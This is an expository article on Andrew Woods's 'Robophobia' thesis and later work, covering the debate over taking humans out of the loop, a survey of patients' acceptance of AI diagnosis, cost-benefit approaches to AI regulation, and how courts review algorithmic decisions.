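Woods gives three good reasons to be wary of machines, the first of which is inequality. If self-driving cars reduced deaths overall but increased them for one group, lawmakers could reasonably reject the cars. He adds that the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors abused Black men, gives Black Americans reason to distrust new medical experiments.

His concern about corporate power connects the article to his work on platforms. He thinks people can reasonably refuse even an algorithm that helps all its users equally, because it may make them dependent on its owner. This is a large exception to his view that people should judge algorithms on performance, since a few big companies make many of them.

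The last concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust a result too much because a machine produced it. Woods considers it as harmful as robophobia, so a policy that simply made people trust machines more would replace one error with the other.

### Four remedies

Woods first proposes reversing the default. Officials would assume that a robot should do a job unless someone made a good case for a human, instead of asking whether the robot should replace a person. Driverless cars might get licenses automatically, while human drivers would have to request special ones.

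Designers could also make machines easier to accept by giving them human traits or letting users control them a little. One proposal is for an algorithm to pause before answering, as if it were thinking. But acceptance is useful only if it is warranted, and human traits can mislead users. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) warned in *Strange Loops* that when an automated system seems to involve a person, users may not understand what is deciding their case and may lose a meaningful chance to contest the decision. Woods hopes that humanlike machines will instead remind people that machines can err.

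The mildest remedy for bias against robots that "Robophobia" proposes is education. For example, a news report about a driverless car crash could mention how many people died in crashes of human-driven cars over the same period. Woods also describes Shelly, a robot tortoise that South Korean researchers built to discourage children from hitting robots. When a child struck it, Shelly withdrew into its shell and stopped playing, which cut the abuse in half.

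The most radical remedy is to ban humans from the loop in some settings. This conflicts with his advice on design, because people accept algorithms more readily when they can adjust them, and a ban would remove that control.

### Taking people out of the loop

Woods bases the ban on a safety ranking: "Robot only > human only > human and robot". A machine may outperform a person, yet the two together may do worse than the person alone, because the person stops paying attention or overrules the machine at the wrong moment. In 2020 he called this the most rational order of preference "in many instances", but by 2022 he wrote only that it might hold in some scenarios.

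One of his examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. The crash shows how badly a handover can go, but not that the machine would have done better alone, because the autopilot disconnected when it lost reliable readings. Aviation as a whole also contradicts the bottom of the ranking. Woods writes that automation's safety gains far outweigh its risks, and airlines achieved those gains with pilots still in the cockpit.

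His other main example is a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson (2018) of how judges used algorithmic risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Most judges ignored or overruled the recommendations. This supports his point that an accurate algorithm may achieve little when people are free to disregard it. But a judge who ignores a score decides much as before, so the study gives little reason to think that a judge with an algorithm does worse than a judge alone.

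Later evidence supports only part of the ranking. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person tended to reduce performance. But on average, people working with AI did better than people working without it.

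In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share Woods's complaint but not his solution. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person to a machine creates a new system with its own ways of failing, but lawmakers who reason from such lists expect it to combine the strengths of both. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, the automated flight control system was flawed, but Boeing had also not given pilots adequate information about it. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the training and the controls, and to decide what the person is there to do.

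A person may be involved in an automated decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as treating people with dignity or taking responsibility for the result. Woods rejects the idea that people have a right to a human decision regardless of its quality. Someone who believes in that right could accept all his evidence about error rates and still want a human judge. Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned humans from taking part in automated decisions. They traced the idea of such a ban to a 2022 manuscript by the law professor Orly Lobel, although Woods had suggested removing people in his 2020 essay.

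The remedy also troubled Ralph Losey, a lawyer who specialized in searching electronic evidence, although he called the article "groundbreaking" in a three-part review, EDRM's *Robophobia*. Losey had spent years teaching a method in which lawyers train software to find relevant documents and the software corrects some of the lawyers' mistakes. He accepted that people in the loop cause errors, and relied on quality checks by both people and software to catch them. He expected computers to one day exceed the knowledge of the lawyers who train them. People could then leave the loop, perhaps returning only to hear a limited appeal.

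## Later work on AI: patients, policymakers and courts

In "Robophobia", Woods used other people's experiments to argue that bias makes people turn down machines that outperform humans. By the time he published it, he and five others, including the health law professor Christopher Robertson, had run their own experiment to test whether patients would accept a diagnosis from AI.

### Would patients choose the machine?

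For *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson, Woods and colleagues first interviewed 24 patients from clinics in Tucson during 2020. They asked the patients to imagine feeling tired and achy, having a family history of leukemia and needing a second opinion. The patients could see an oncologist, go to an AI lab that was "more accurate than the oncologist", or pay $1,000 to do both. Most chose only the oncologist. Several said their own experience with technology suggested that an AI system could fail, or thought a doctor would tailor treatment to them better. Some were confident that God would work through human physicians.

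For the main experiment, in early 2021, the polling firm YouGov supplied 2,675 responses from American adults, with extra respondents from minority groups. Each person read a story in which a family doctor offered a choice between Dr. Williams, a specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where a machine would do all the analysis. Insurance would pay for only one. The researchers varied eight details at random:

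- whether the suspected illness was leukemia or sleep apnea;
- whether the doctor said that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists;
- whether a counselor at the AI clinic would spend 45 minutes asking about the patient's values and goals;
- whether the AI would tailor its advice to the patient, using 36 measurements;
- whether its designers had tested it for racial bias;
- whether they had tested it for financial bias;
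- whether the family doctor would explain the results or leave the patient to read them online;
- whether the doctor recommended the AI clinic to all patients or left the choice open.

Each of the eight details had two versions, which makes 256 possible stories. Everyone saw one version of every detail, so the researchers could use the whole sample to test all eight details.

After weighting to match the US population, 52.9 percent chose the specialist and 47.1 percent chose the AI clinic. Only three of the details made a statistically significant difference. The doctor's statement that the AI was more accurate had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 1.48. The other two were the session with a counselor (1.27) and the doctor's recommendation (1.25).

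An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If a share p of people choose the AI clinic, their odds of choosing it are

p / (1 − p)

If 42 percent of the people who heard nothing about accuracy had chosen the AI clinic, their odds of choosing it would have been 0.42 / 0.58, or about 0.72. Multiplying by 1.48 gives odds of 1.07 for the people who heard that the AI was more accurate, or a share of 1.07 / 2.07, which is 52 percent. About ten more people in every hundred would therefore have chosen the AI clinic after hearing that it was more accurate.

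The 42 percent is an estimate based on the odds ratio, because Robertson and colleagues did not publish separate shares for the two groups. Each group was about half the sample, and 42 and 52 average to the 47 percent who chose the AI overall. The estimate is rough because the odds ratio comes from an unweighted analysis that left out inattentive respondents. Given the ratio's margin of error (1.24 to 1.77), between 50 and 54 percent of those who heard that the AI was more accurate would have chosen it.

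Perault and Woods (2024) wrote in *Governing Robophobia* that a majority in this experiment preferred a human's advice even after hearing that a robot would be more accurate. That is true of the interviews, but survey respondents who heard about the AI's accuracy seem to have split about evenly. Resistance to the AI was also fairly easy to shift. If the three effects multiply, as the statistical model assumes, a clinic with all three advantages would attract about 58 percent of patients, compared with 37 percent for a clinic with none.

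Black respondents had 27 percent lower odds of choosing the AI than White respondents, which fits the distrust of medical experiments that Woods had discussed in "Robophobia". Assurances about racial bias did not significantly change the choices of Black respondents or of the sample as a whole. Native Americans chose the AI more often than White respondents, which the researchers could not explain.

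The researchers expected more people to accept the AI if the family doctor promised to explain its findings and make the final judgment. They were most surprised that this promise had no significant effect. That may be because the doctor made the same promise about results from "either clinic", which gave patients no reason to prefer the AI to the specialist.

Later surveys let people choose a combination of doctor and machine. In 2023, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues asked 13,806 patients in 43 countries who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate (*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 2025). They found that 72.9 percent wanted both to take part and the physician to decide, 6.6 percent wanted a physician alone, and 4.4 percent wanted AI alone. Many of the people who chose Dr. Williams in the earlier experiment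 may therefore have been rejecting a machine working by itself, the only kind that experiment offered.

Answers to another of the 2023 questions support Woods more. Asked to choose between an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not, 70.2 percent of respondents chose the first. The question did not specify how much more accurate the second was. The hospitals surveyed whoever was available and willing, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general.

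Accuracy still matters a great deal to patients. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a December 2024 experiment in which 3,000 American adults each judged 12 imaginary medical visits. AI that performed at least as well as specialists raised the chance that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5 percent, while the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4 percent. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies and found that acceptance depended mainly on how well patients expected AI to work and how easy it seemed to use. Loss of human contact was among the main barriers.

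These results complicate Woods's advice to take people out of the loop, because most patients want a doctor and a machine together, the combination he had ranked least safe in some settings.

### Counting benefits as well as harms

Perault and Woods applied the idea of robophobia to lawmakers. They reasoned that officials who share the public's bias will overestimate the risks of AI and write rules that do more harm than good. *Lawfare* lists Matt Perault as head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter regulation. But the two had been developing these ideas for some time. Woods lists joint essays on policy experiments in 2022 and on cost-benefit analysis in privacy law in 2023.

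Their program consists of testing, evaluation and learning. One way to test is a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for a limited time so that a company can try out a product while officials monitor the results. A regulator can try out a new rule in the same way. Perault and Woods also want companies to do more "red teaming", or structured testing of their models, and to compare the risks they find with the risks of not using AI. They would avoid restricting AI in advance unless someone can identify a clear harm that exceeds the harm of doing nothing.

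For evaluation, Perault and Woods prefer cost-benefit analysis to the impact assessments that several bills would require. Those assessments usually cover only harms. One California proposal defined an assessment as a "risk-based evaluation". The two would treat a cost-benefit analysis as useful evidence, but not as decisive.

Perault and Woods use "learning" to mean that governments should train their own staff and pay for research on whether AI rules work. Many bills require labels or watermarks on AI-generated content, for example, but there is little evidence that users notice them or that they deter anyone. Perault and Woods also want officials to talk about AI differently, and even suggest a public service announcement with the line "This is your brain without AI." That goes beyond correcting a bias, because a government that advertises AI while its own trials are still running has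 prejudged the results.

There is a good case for assessments that concentrate on harm. A company already has strong reasons to find and advertise its product's benefits, so the law may only need to make it look for the harms.

Benefits can also be easier to measure than harms. An employer that screens applicants with software knows how much staff time it saves, but a qualified applicant whom the software rejects may never learn why. Perault and Woods worry about the opposite error, in which people notice crashes but overlook the ones that were prevented. Which error is more likely depends on the product, since police record road deaths but no one keeps a similar record of wrongly rejected applicants.

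A cost-benefit total can also hide how unevenly losses are distributed. Suppose a system saves a million people $10 each but wrongly costs a hundred people $50,000 each. The system passes because its $10 million in gains exceeds its $5 million in losses, even though a hundred people bear all the losses. An analyst can give such losses extra weight, and a law can require compensation. Woods had made an exception for unequal harm in "Robophobia", but he and Perault did not mention it in 2024.

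The people who lose out often have the least choice. Levesque (2024) argues that privileged people can avoid punitive AI systems and deal with humans instead. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, focuses on landlords, employers, insurers, police and courts, whose decisions people usually cannot avoid by going elsewhere. For systems like these, a legislature could require a full count of costs and benefits and still forbid certain harms outright.

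### When courts review an algorithm

People who have already lost something because of an algorithm's decision may ask a court to overrule it. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should receive. The state then introduced an algorithm. A nurse still visited and filled in a questionnaire, but the algorithm sorted the answers into categories that determined the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

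Patients sued, and their lawyers discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that affected hundreds of people. The state defended the algorithm as more consistent than the nurses. In 2018 a state judge stopped the use of the algorithm because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it, so he did not have to decide whether the algorithm worked well.

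Courts have also reviewed algorithms that score teachers. Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' case go to trial because they had no way to check their scores for mistakes. But he rejected their claim that the formula was too unreliable to use, since the district needed only a rational basis for choosing it. In 2016 a New York judge had thrown out a teacher's rating as "arbitrary and capricious" after it fell from 14 points out of 20 to 1, although her students had done about as well as the year before.

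The leading decision in criminal cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, rated him a high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a secret formula. The court upheld the sentence, noting that he could check the information used to calculate the score and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. It also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the program's limits.

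None of these rulings turned on whether the algorithm made better decisions than people would have, which is the comparison Woods cares about most.

### Borrowing rules of deference

Woods discusses this problem in an article on judicial deference, in which a court gives weight to another body's decision instead of deciding the matter afresh. In July 2025 he listed the article as a work in progress titled "A Deference Regime for Algorithms". Krieger calls it "A Deference Regime for Machines" and describes it as forthcoming, but doesn't name a journal. Her short summary for Loyola appears to be the only public account of its argument.

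According to Krieger, Woods thinks the problem may be more familiar than it looks, as he did about data stored abroad. He points to administrative law, corporate law and contract law, where courts have spent centuries working out how far to trust other decision-makers. A court could borrow from the existing rules, though Krieger does not report which ones Woods would apply to which algorithms.

A court usually upholds a government agency's policy if the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation, even if the judge would have chosen differently. When shareholders challenge a business decision, the court presumes that the directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, but it examines the decision much more closely if they had a conflict of interest. Courts also enforce most contracts without asking whether the bargain was wise, unless there was something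 like fraud or duress.

Each kind of deference has its own justification, which does not always apply to algorithms. Courts respect contracts because the parties agreed to them, but Dobbs never agreed to let software set her hours. Directors answer to shareholders, who can replace them. Agencies are the closest match, since legislatures give them power partly for their expertise. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that automation undermines this justification. An agency that relies on software it does not understand is no longer using the expertise that earned it deference.

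Bell (2021) adds that AI can be opaque and rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense. Both problems conflict with the principles that agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria, make rules with a rational purpose and let outsiders review their decisions.

The law of agencies also changed in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision overruled *Chevron*. Under *Chevron*, decided in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The change weakens Woods's idea less than it might seem, because *Chevron* concerned the meaning of statutes, and courts still defer to agencies on many questions of fact and policy. Mingdong He, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *He on Expertise as Evidence* (2026), writes that *Loper Bright* "removes a shortcut, not the problem". Judges still need a way to get technical facts right. It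 is also unclear how much the formal rules matter, since Stiglitz's *Deference Realities* (2026) raises the possibility that they have no effect on whether agencies win in court.

If the judge in the Arkansas case had required only a sensible reason for wanting consistent decisions before deferring to the state, the state would probably have won and the error about cerebral palsy would have remained. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes "deference to audit", under which agencies would earn deference by evaluating their AI tools in ways that others can check. A test on past patients with cerebral palsy might have exposed the error before anyone lost care. Ashley Deeks, writing in the *Columbia Law Review* (2019), instead wanted judges to demand explanations of how algorithms reach their results. Such explanations would have helped the Houston teachers, although a score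 can be wrong even when its explanation is clear.

Thomas A. Smith, a law professor in San Diego, accepts that following a machine that is reliably better than people is often rational. But in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he warns that people who do so throughout their careers may lose the judgment they need to control it, especially if they have to justify only their disagreements with it. Woods's proposal to make robots the default would create that kind of imbalance. A court could reduce it by requiring officials to give reasons for following a score as well as for rejecting one.

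### A book in progress

Woods is now bringing his research together in a book. Krieger reports that it is about when the state, rather than the market, should set the rules, and when machines should make decisions instead of humans. She gives no title or publication date.

He describes himself as a "techno-realist", a label that a group of American writers promoted in a 1998 manifesto as a middle way between enthusiasm for new technology and hostility to it. "I want flying cars, but I also want sensible regulation," he told Krieger.
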